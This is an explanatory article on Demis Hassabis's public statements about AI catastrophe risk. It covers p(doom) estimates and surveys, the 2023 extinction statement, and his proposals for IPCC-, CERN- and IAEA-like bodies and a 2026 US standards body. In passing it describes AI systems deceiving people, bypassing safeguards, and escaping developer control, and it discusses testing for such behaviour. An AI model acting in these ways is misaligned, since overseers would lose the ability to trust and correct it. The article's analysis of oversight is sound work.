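# Demis Hassabis on AI catastrophe: "non-zero" risk, no probability, and a CERN for AI

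## Who Hassabis is and what he signed in 2023

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind, later called Google DeepMind, in London in 2010 and led it until August 2026. Between 2023 and 2025 he said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, declined to put a probability on it, and called for international bodies to oversee the technology. During those years, his company was competing to build the world's most capable AI systems.

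Hassabis was a chess prodigy and then a computer game designer before he earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2009. He started DeepMind with Shane Legg, a fellow researcher there, and Mustafa Suleyman, a family friend. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use intelligence to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014. Two years later, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the company's work on predicting the shapes of proteins. When Hassabis moved from running the lab to chairing it, he told staff in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that he had been working towards general intelligence his whole life and felt it was close at hand.

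That aim is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis uses the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, a stricter standard than many people apply. In the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) described AGI as AI that can match or exceed people at a wide variety of tasks. A system that wrote excellent software but could not come up with a new scientific hypothesis might meet Roose's definition but would not meet Hassabis's.

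Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as an attack that cuts off a country's power or water, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risk, its most severe form, is the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even an event that killed one person in ten, which would be worse than any war in history, would not necessarily be existential.

Such harm could come from misuse, when people use AI destructively, for example to help them make a pathogen. It could also come from loss of control, when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop it. Keeping a model away from criminals helps prevent misuse but does little to prevent loss of control. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) also lists competitive pressure between developers and failures inside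 organisations, such as an accidental leak. These two causes mostly add to the danger by making misuse or loss of control more likely. For example, a company in a race may release a system that it does not know how to control.

### P(doom) and the surveys

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable irreversible disaster. The name is a half-joking use of the notation P(A), the probability of an event A. The earliest known use is a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members took an interest in AI risk long before most academics did. For years, few people outside that community and some AI researchers used the term. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, began to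 warn publicly of the dangers, and interviewers started asking AI executives for their estimates.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people on such lists disagree about AI, but their estimates also differ because they were answering different questions.

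"Doom" has no fixed meaning. The researcher Paul Christiano appears on the list at 46%, his April 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover, which is what many readers would picture, was about half that. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears at 10–25%. He has described the upper figure as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

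Estimates also differ in their time spans and conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving named no time horizon in the interview that Klainerman cites. Williams's figure was for the next three years and assumed that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. So the two men may well agree, or Irving may be the more pessimistic.

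*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts Hinton at 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts him at 10–20%. Hinton has given both figures, above 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking others' views into account.

A survey at least asks everyone the same question. For the best-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers in October 2023 and received replies from 2,778, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. By Kauk's count, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Respondents in universities and in industry had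 the same median.

The wording of the question affected the answers. The researchers asked a separate, randomly chosen group how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Extinction by that one route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet this group gave higher estimates, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, according to the 2024 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Naming a mechanism seems to make the event easier to imagine, and people then rate it as more likely. A third group, asked only about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. These are rough impressions, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not reliable.

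Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions took an AI doomer's point of view, so that merely asking them promoted the idea of an existential threat. In *FAQ*, Grace, the survey's lead author, answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because leading questions could also influence people who had barely considered the subject. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives a further reason for caution, since it found that many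 AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

The 2023 answers are also getting old. Respondents then gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and they might well answer differently now. Grace ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. In November 2026, Kauk still used the 2023 figures as the human benchmark.

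There is newer evidence on a different question. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute asked for separate answers for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median answers were these:

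| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel gave both the lowest and highest figures, which differ by a factor of 125, for the same definition of the disaster. The estimates depend just as much on the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

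### The extinction statement

The statement Hassabis signed in 2023 avoids all of these difficulties because it contains no number. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the 22-word sentence on 30 May. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then groups that risk with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It came with a short preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted was more than twice as long as the statement. According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared the worry.

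More than 350 people initially signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Hassabis is third on the list, after Hinton and Bengio, as CEO of Google DeepMind. The heads of two other leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Both of DeepMind's other founders signed, Legg as its chief AGI scientist and Suleyman as head of a new company, Inflection AI. So did Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and David Silver, one of the scientists behind AlphaGo. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) counted 38 signatories from Google DeepMind.

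Signatories of the 2023 statement held that extinction from AI belongs in the same class of priority as pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already address with treaties and standing budgets. Signing implies a belief that the risk is real and can be reduced, since it makes no sense to prioritise mitigating the inevitable, but it doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Someone who put the chance at 1% could therefore sign as honestly as someone who put it at 50%, and so could Hassabis, who gives no figure.

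The sentence also contains no specific proposals. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that this was deliberate, because a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message and a short statement allowed experts who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies to sign together. As a result, the text binds nobody. A signatory might favour licences for AI developers or an international inspectorate, or might want no new law at all. The text also doesn't ask companies to slow down, unlike the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause, which Hassabis did not sign.

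Hassabis later said that he had thought hard before signing the statement. He would have liked another sentence on the good that AI could do, but he signed because he thought it important for credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. His reading is narrower than the wording suggests. The statement calls for treating the risk like nuclear war, and a person can accept that a risk exists without wanting that.

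Critics doubted the company leaders' motives. Popular Science ran the headline *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which can help its maker attract investors. Others suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by asking for safeguards that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Altman had spoken in favour of government licences for makers of the largest models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that the alarm came from the same people who had poured billions of dollars into these companies. Human Rights Watch objected instead that talk of speculative future risks distracted from the harm that AI was already doing.

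The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that many of the signatories had no AI models to sell. More than 100 were professors of AI. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points to signatories who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, and to scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Hinton had left his job at Google that same month so that he could speak more freely. A few of the academics also worked for AI companies, including Silver, who held a chair at University College London while working for Google DeepMind, but they are too few to undermine the argument.

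The reply shows that a person could believe the statement without profiting from it. It doesn't show why Hassabis signed, since a warning can be both sincere and commercially useful. In 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind and long before anyone was proposing licences for AI models, Legg told readers of LessWrong that the chance of disaster from advanced AI might be anywhere from 5% to 50%. This is slight evidence of sincerity, and it bears more on Legg than on Hassabis, though Hassabis had chosen to found the company with him.

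## Why he gives no probability, and what "non-zero" means

The extinction statement did not require Hassabis to give a probability, but interviewers kept asking him for one. He declined in three interviews between February 2024 and December 2025, each time calling the risk "non-zero".

### Three answers

In February 2024, the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, asked Hassabis what his p(doom) was in the episode *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, paraphrased the reply in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis said the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun indicated that nobody knew, and that putting a probability on the outcome was nonsense. He did know that the risk was non-zero, so it was worth debating and researching carefully. Even if the risk was relatively small, he wanted society to prepare before "the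 eve of AGI". He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

In July 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), calling it a "ridiculous question". Fridman defined p(doom) as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, which would include a nuclear war with no AI involved, but Hassabis answered only about AI. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said he had no number because one would imply "a level of precision that is not there". He said the risk was "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", and he found that sobering enough.

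Hassabis gave the third answer on 4 December 2025, when Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news site Axios, interviewed him on stage in San Francisco. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) covers his AGI forecast and his fear of cyberattacks on energy and water systems, but not p(doom). TeamDay's summary of the video, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, reports that he again called p(doom) "non-zero" and dismissed exact percentages as "nonsense because no one knows". He added that a non-zero risk requires "significant resources and attention".

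His view barely changed over those 22 months. The only real addition is "probably non-negligible", which may be just a change of wording, since he was already asking for careful research and preparation in 2024. Only the Fridman answer comes from a full transcript, so small differences between the other two mean little.

The list of things he wanted done did grow. In 2024 he asked for debate and research, and in 2025 for about ten times as much work on the risks. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed outside testing of the most capable models and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown, but it gave no probability either.

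### From uncertainty to "cautious optimism"

Hassabis gives no probability because experts disagree and nobody yet knows what AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will improve or how controllable they will be. He told Fridman that some of the problems may prove easier than researchers expect and others harder. Giving a single figure would imply that somebody had already worked all this out.

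Hassabis's next premise is that the stakes are huge in both directions, because AI could help cure diseases and end energy scarcity, or it could lead to catastrophe. He also sees danger in going without AI. He told Fridman that, given climate change, ageing and limited resources, he would be "really worried for humanity" if he did not know that something like AI was coming. He concludes that "cautious optimism" is the only rational approach, which means continuing to build AI while doing far more research to define and address the risks.

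The first premise is weaker than it looks, because one can still make an estimate when experts disagree. If Hassabis could not tell whether Hinton or LeCun was right, he could give them equal weight. Averaging the midpoint of Hinton's 10–20% with LeCun's figure of below 0.01% gives about 7.5%. Adding Yampolskiy's 99.9% with the same weight raises the average to about 38%. The estimate depends heavily on who counts as an expert, and this supports Hassabis's distrust of such numbers more than the disagreement itself does.

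He doesn't treat the two men as equally credible on everything. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes a public quarrel in December 2025, in which LeCun called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS" and Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". They were arguing about intelligence, not extinction, but LeCun is calm about extinction partly because he believes today's methods will not lead to dangerous machines. Anyone who rejects that belief should therefore give his low estimate less weight. Mowshowitz was already disappointed in 2024 that Hassabis claimed to be unable to choose between Hinton's arguments and LeCun's, and doubted that Hassabis was being fully genuine.

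Great uncertainty and high stakes also don't by themselves favour going ahead. Someone who thought catastrophe more likely than not would find it reckless to continue, and someone who put it at one in a billion would see little need for caution. "Cautious optimism" makes sense only somewhere in between, so Hassabis must have rough, unstated limits in mind. The views of Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, show why those limits matter. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three and urged the leading companies to slow their largest training runs.

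Fridman also asked whether Hassabis worried more about people abusing AI or about AI itself. Hassabis said the two dangers operate over different timescales and are "equally important to address". Misuse is the nearer danger. He wants researchers everywhere to be able to build on powerful systems, but he said he had not heard a clear way to allow this while keeping them from criminals and rogue states. Loss of control becomes more pressing as systems become more autonomous. The two problems are also linked, because AI might give early warning of an attempt to make a weapon, but only if that AI is reliable.

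He called the two dangers equally important, but that doesn't make them equally likely, and he didn't say which was more likely. His answer does show a weakness of p(doom), which uses one number to cover both a danger that is near and one that may be years away. He could avoid that problem by estimating each one separately.

### Does uncertainty rule out a number?

In the subjective theory of probability, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, and it doesn't require any measurement. You can find your own probability for an event by asking whether it would surprise you more or less than drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten, or of a thousand. On this view, deep uncertainty, such as uncertainty about what AI will do, is the normal reason for using a probability.

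Someone who thinks a single figure sounds too exact can give a range instead. Legg's 2011 estimate of 5% to 50% could hardly mislead anyone about its precision. "Non-zero" is also a range, but it is the widest one possible and rules out only the view that catastrophe is impossible.

Hassabis also gives rough numbers on other uncertain questions. He told Fridman he saw about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and that it was "kind of 50/50" whether reaching it would need new ideas or just larger versions of existing methods. He expects AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. In a 2026 interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, he mentions having a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. Listeners understand that these are informed guesses, and they could understand an estimate of the risk of catastrophe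 the same way.

By his own forecast of AGI, the "better answer" he promised may also come late. He gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030, and five years from the Hard Fork interview is early 2029. The answer could therefore come on the eve of AGI, and he said nobody should wait until then.

There are good reasons to treat the two questions differently. A forecast of AGI can draw on trends, such as the growth in computing power and the rise in test scores, and new results can change it. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Hassabis thought AGI could be four years away or less, because he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. By the end of 2030, people will be able to check whether he was right. A forecast of extinction has no such evidence to draw on, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Gold's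 *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate. In December 2025, Hassabis guessed that AGI still needed one or two breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo or the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He forecasts AGI even though no trend line can date those breakthroughs. Engineers have also estimated the odds of disasters that had not yet happened. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves to put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. AI researchers have nothing as solid as those failure rates, so they should give a much wider range, but that doesn't justify giving no estimate.

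Mowshowitz reached much the same verdict in 2024. He thought this was the wrong way for Hassabis to handle probabilities in his own head, but "plausibly a smart way to handle public relations", given how people react to a specific number.

Events in September 2026 supported the second half of that judgement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The report explains that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but people outside compared it with the risk they would accept from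 an aeroplane.

Some critics attacked the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that it sounded scientific and lent authority to a claim with no data behind it. Gold thought most people without technical training would assume that "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job was an expert estimate. Yet Hubinger had said only "over 10%" and presented it as a personal view. So Hassabis seems right about how audiences hear these figures, even though a probability need not imply precision. But a listener who hears only "non-zero" can't tell whether his view is closer to LeCun's or Hinton's.

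### Leaders who answer anyway

Other prominent people share his dislike of the question but still give a figure. "I really hate that term," Amodei said of p(doom) in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), before putting his at 25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", although he has offered some himself. The same article lists Elon Musk at about 20%. Voters and regulators can use these figures to see roughly how worried each man is, though the figures don't show that any of them knows more than Hassabis does.

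Google DeepMind's executives have stayed closer to Hassabis's position. In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, by then the company's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She also said it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

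Ibrahim applies the rule more evenly than Hassabis does. She was just as sceptical of confident predictions of abundance, such as Musk's that money will not matter by 2036, and said nobody can really predict what the future will look like. Hassabis won't give odds of disaster, but he does give numbers for when AGI will arrive and how large its effects will be. Legg, Irving and Turner, who have all worked at the lab, have given figures for the risk.

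### What each word can justify

The difference between "non-zero" and "non-negligible" matters because policies have drawbacks. "Non-zero" covers a wide range of risks. With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 0.001% chance of extinction means 82,000 expected deaths, while a 10% chance, which is 10,000 times as high, means 820 million.

Even 82,000 deaths would be roughly twice the number of people killed on American roads in a year. But "non-zero" also covers a chance of one in a trillion, for which the expected toll is less than a hundredth of one death. Because the word sets no lower limit, it can support only cheap measures, such as watching for warning signs and paying for a little research. In December 2025, Hassabis said that a non-zero risk demands significant resources, but to support that claim he would need the stronger word he had used in July.

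"Non-negligible" means that the risk is large enough to affect what people should do. If Hassabis is right, governments have grounds for demanding precautions such as large safety budgets or tests that delay a model's release. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected lives. A cut that large is possible only if the risk is at least 0.1% to begin with. If the risk were 0.001%, eliminating it would save 82,000 expected lives.

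A slowdown is a harder case, since it would also delay the benefits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that slowing AI for a year would cost a million lives that faster medical research would have saved. To break even, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.012 percentage points. How demanding that is depends on the size of the risk:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Share of the risk a slowdown must remove to break even |
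|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 82,000 | More than all of it |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | About 12% |
| 10% | 820 million | About 0.12% |

The calculation leaves out future generations. Counting their loss would strengthen the case for slowing down, while a larger medical benefit would weaken it. On these assumptions, a slowdown could not do more good than harm at the lowest risk, but at the highest, even a very small reduction in risk would justify it. The 0.1% chance of extinction in the middle row is surely non-negligible, but whether to slow down would depend on how much the extra year reduced that risk.

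Hassabis's July 2026 essay proposes that a standards body coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary". To decide whether a slowdown was necessary, its members would need at least a rough idea of how large the risk was and how much a delay would reduce it, which the word "non-negligible" does not give them.

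## What a CERN, an IAEA and an IPCC for AI would do

Hassabis described the institutions he wanted in an interview with the Guardian in October 2023, about a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. He said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and must not respond as slowly as it had to the climate. DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes him as saying "I think we have to start with something like the IPCC", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He wanted this to be followed by an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and "maybe" one day by a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that "actually audits these things".

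An IPCC for AI would be the easiest of the three to set up, because governments give up very little by accepting reports from scientists. A CERN would be harder because they would have to pay for a laboratory, and an IAEA would be hardest because they would have to let inspectors in.

In April 2025, Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. Hassabis named international standards and cooperation "as we get towards the final steps of AGI". Three months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Fridman asked whether AI would have its own Manhattan Project. Hassabis said he hoped instead for "more like a CERN project", in which the best minds would "carefully complete the final steps" before anyone deployed the result. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes him using the phrase "final steps to AGI" again in January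 2026, while discussing a possible pause.

The 2023 laboratory would have studied systems that companies build, but the 2025 version would build the most important system itself. Google and its rivals would therefore have to hand over their work just as it became most valuable. Hassabis wanted this only "if needed", and he didn't say who would decide that the final steps had begun.

### An IPCC for AI

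The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its scientists have done this since 1988, usually in cycles of five to seven years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. This is slow, but governments find it hard to dispute a sentence they have approved. An AI counterpart would assess, for example, how much current models could help someone make a pathogen, or how well developers' safeguards work. It could also narrow the disagreement among experts that Hassabis gives as his reason for having no p(doom).

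Two projects already do much of what an IPCC for AI would do. The governments at the 2023 summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members must report every year on non-military AI. The United States voted against the list of members.

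The first step on Hassabis's list largely exists, but without the line-by-line approval that gives the IPCC much of its political weight. The evidence is also harder to get. Climate scientists publish their data, whereas much of what matters most about AI is inside companies, in unreleased models and internal test results. The evidence also dates quickly, since a new model can make a chapter out of date before it is published. Frequent updates help with that. Companies could also give the panel confidential access, much as some developers already let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release. But readers would then have to take some of the panel's findings on trust, which the IPCC's readers don't.

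Hassabis's view of climate policy raises a further difficulty. He told Perrigo he did not expect collective action on the climate to come quickly enough to make a meaningful difference, and was relying on new technology instead. By then the IPCC had been publishing assessments for 35 years. They helped governments reach the Paris Agreement, but only in 2015, 25 years after the first assessment. If AGI is as close as Hassabis thinks, a panel of scientists can inform the later institutions but can't be relied on to bring them about in time.

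### A CERN for AI

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and its members, now 25, share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Its founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results public. The arrangement has lasted partly because discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be sold, so no company wants to build a rival collider.

Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI, and says the idea of a CERN-like coalition is increasingly prominent. Supporters of the idea disagree about what the coalition would do. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution that would study how models work internally and how to make them reliable, but would also scale promising methods into cutting-edge systems, develop applications and improve hardware. It would have permanent staff,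 and some of its programme directors would fund outside teams, as the American research agency DARPA does. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage goes further and imagines countries and companies pooling their resources in one civilian project, which is close to Hassabis's 2025 version.

The larger version would be difficult because AGI would have enormous commercial and military value. CERN spends well under $2 billion a year, while the big technology companies together spend hundreds of billions on AI. A joint laboratory would need either that kind of money or the companies' own chips and staff. It also couldn't publish everything, as CERN does, because that would give the finished system to the criminals and rogue states that Hassabis worries about. Its members would have to keep the system secret together, even though some of them spy on each other.

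Brundage mentions other models, including the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. ITER better answers the objection about value, since working fusion would be worth a great deal, and China, the United States, Russia and the European Union are building it together. They signed the agreement in 2006 and now expect to start research in 2034.

The safety laboratory of 2023 looks much more practical. A method for detecting deception in a model is useful to every developer and usually safe to publish. The researchers would still depend on the companies for the most capable models to work on.

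### An IAEA for AI

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let its inspectors check it. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and review camera footage. They can do this because a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium from a reactor or highly enriched uranium from an enrichment plant. If the material doesn't match what a state declared, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council.

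An AI inspectorate would check that developers were training and testing models as they had agreed. But the danger lies in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which fit on a few portable drives. A thief could copy them and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Inspectors would also need an agreed measure of dangerous capability, comparable to the kilogram for nuclear material, and researchers are still arguing about how to test for it.

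The best reply is to inspect the hardware. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The data centres that house them use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how an inspection might work. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the logs matched the record.

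This could expose a large, undeclared training run. It would do little about a stolen copy of a finished model, which needs far fewer chips to run, and it would become less effective as developers learned to train good models with less hardware. Governments would also have to agree on the rules first. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty behind most of its inspections took effect only in 1970, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, which suggests that an inspectorate can be worth having even if it has gaps.

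### "It has to be international"

By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Hassabis doubted that governments would cooperate. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he told Axios, again citing climate change. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communique, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Hassabis still insisted that any rules had to be international, because otherwise nations would compete. He had no specific plan for achieving this, saying only that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part.

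In London in June, he repeated that cooperation was essential and said it was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he suggested that, at a minimum, China and the United States should agree on some basic standards, and he hoped that scientists in different countries would keep in touch. These remarks don't explain why a government that refused to sign a non-binding communique would let inspectors into its data centres.

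### The standards body of July 2026

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis instead proposed starting with the United States, which would set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

The AI body would set benchmark thresholds, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, wherever it was made. Its developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. Working with federal agencies and national laboratories, the body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. The first tests would draw on developers' advice. Later the body would write its own tests and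 keep them secret, so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

Developers would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved "effective and robust". After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Federal supervision of a slowdown might matter because rivals who privately agreed to hold back their products could be breaking competition law.

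According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis had spent months promoting the plan to the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, and wanted the body running before the end of the year. In June, the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules to go by. Hassabis called these events "a bit of a wake-up call".

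The essay doesn't mention the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA. Some of their functions survive in it and others don't:

| Function | Earlier model | In the July 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence for the world's governments | IPCC | Only in part: the body would test models, but for the United States |
| Joint research on safety | CERN, 2023 version | No: it would encourage each lab to fund its own |
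| Building AGI together | CERN, 2025 version | No: the labs would carry on separately, with a possible slowdown |
| Auditing developers | IAEA | Yes, but through tests of models, with no inspection of chips or data centres |
| International membership | All three | Later, if other countries adopt the American standards |

Auditing, which Hassabis put last in 2023 and qualified with a "maybe", now comes first, and the plan no longer includes the joint laboratory. This is more realistic because a country can test models without waiting for a treaty, and the tests would produce some of the evidence that an international panel lacks.

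Under this plan, developers would submit models they were about to release, so a model that a company used only for its own research might never reach the testers, even though it could still escape the company's control. The earlier plans need not have had this gap. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want any agreement to guarantee access to internal systems, partly for this reason, and to tie that access to several years of funding so that a company could not quietly withdraw the access or the funding.

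### Who could block a model

Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the agency could block dangerous models from the day it opened, whereas Hassabis's body would begin by making requests. By 2026, Altman, a competitor of Hassabis, had centred his plan on something closer to the IAEA, the idea Hassabis had placed last. He proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

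Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's essay. The main objection was that the industry would be policing itself, and FINRA's record lends some support to that objection. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites a former head of enforcement who said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay FINRA's fines than to comply with its rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

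Hassabis told Axios that most of the board would be independent, although the essay requires only that it include independent experts. FINRA already requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues report that people still worry about the public members' own conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way banks paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay for deciding what counts as safe. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

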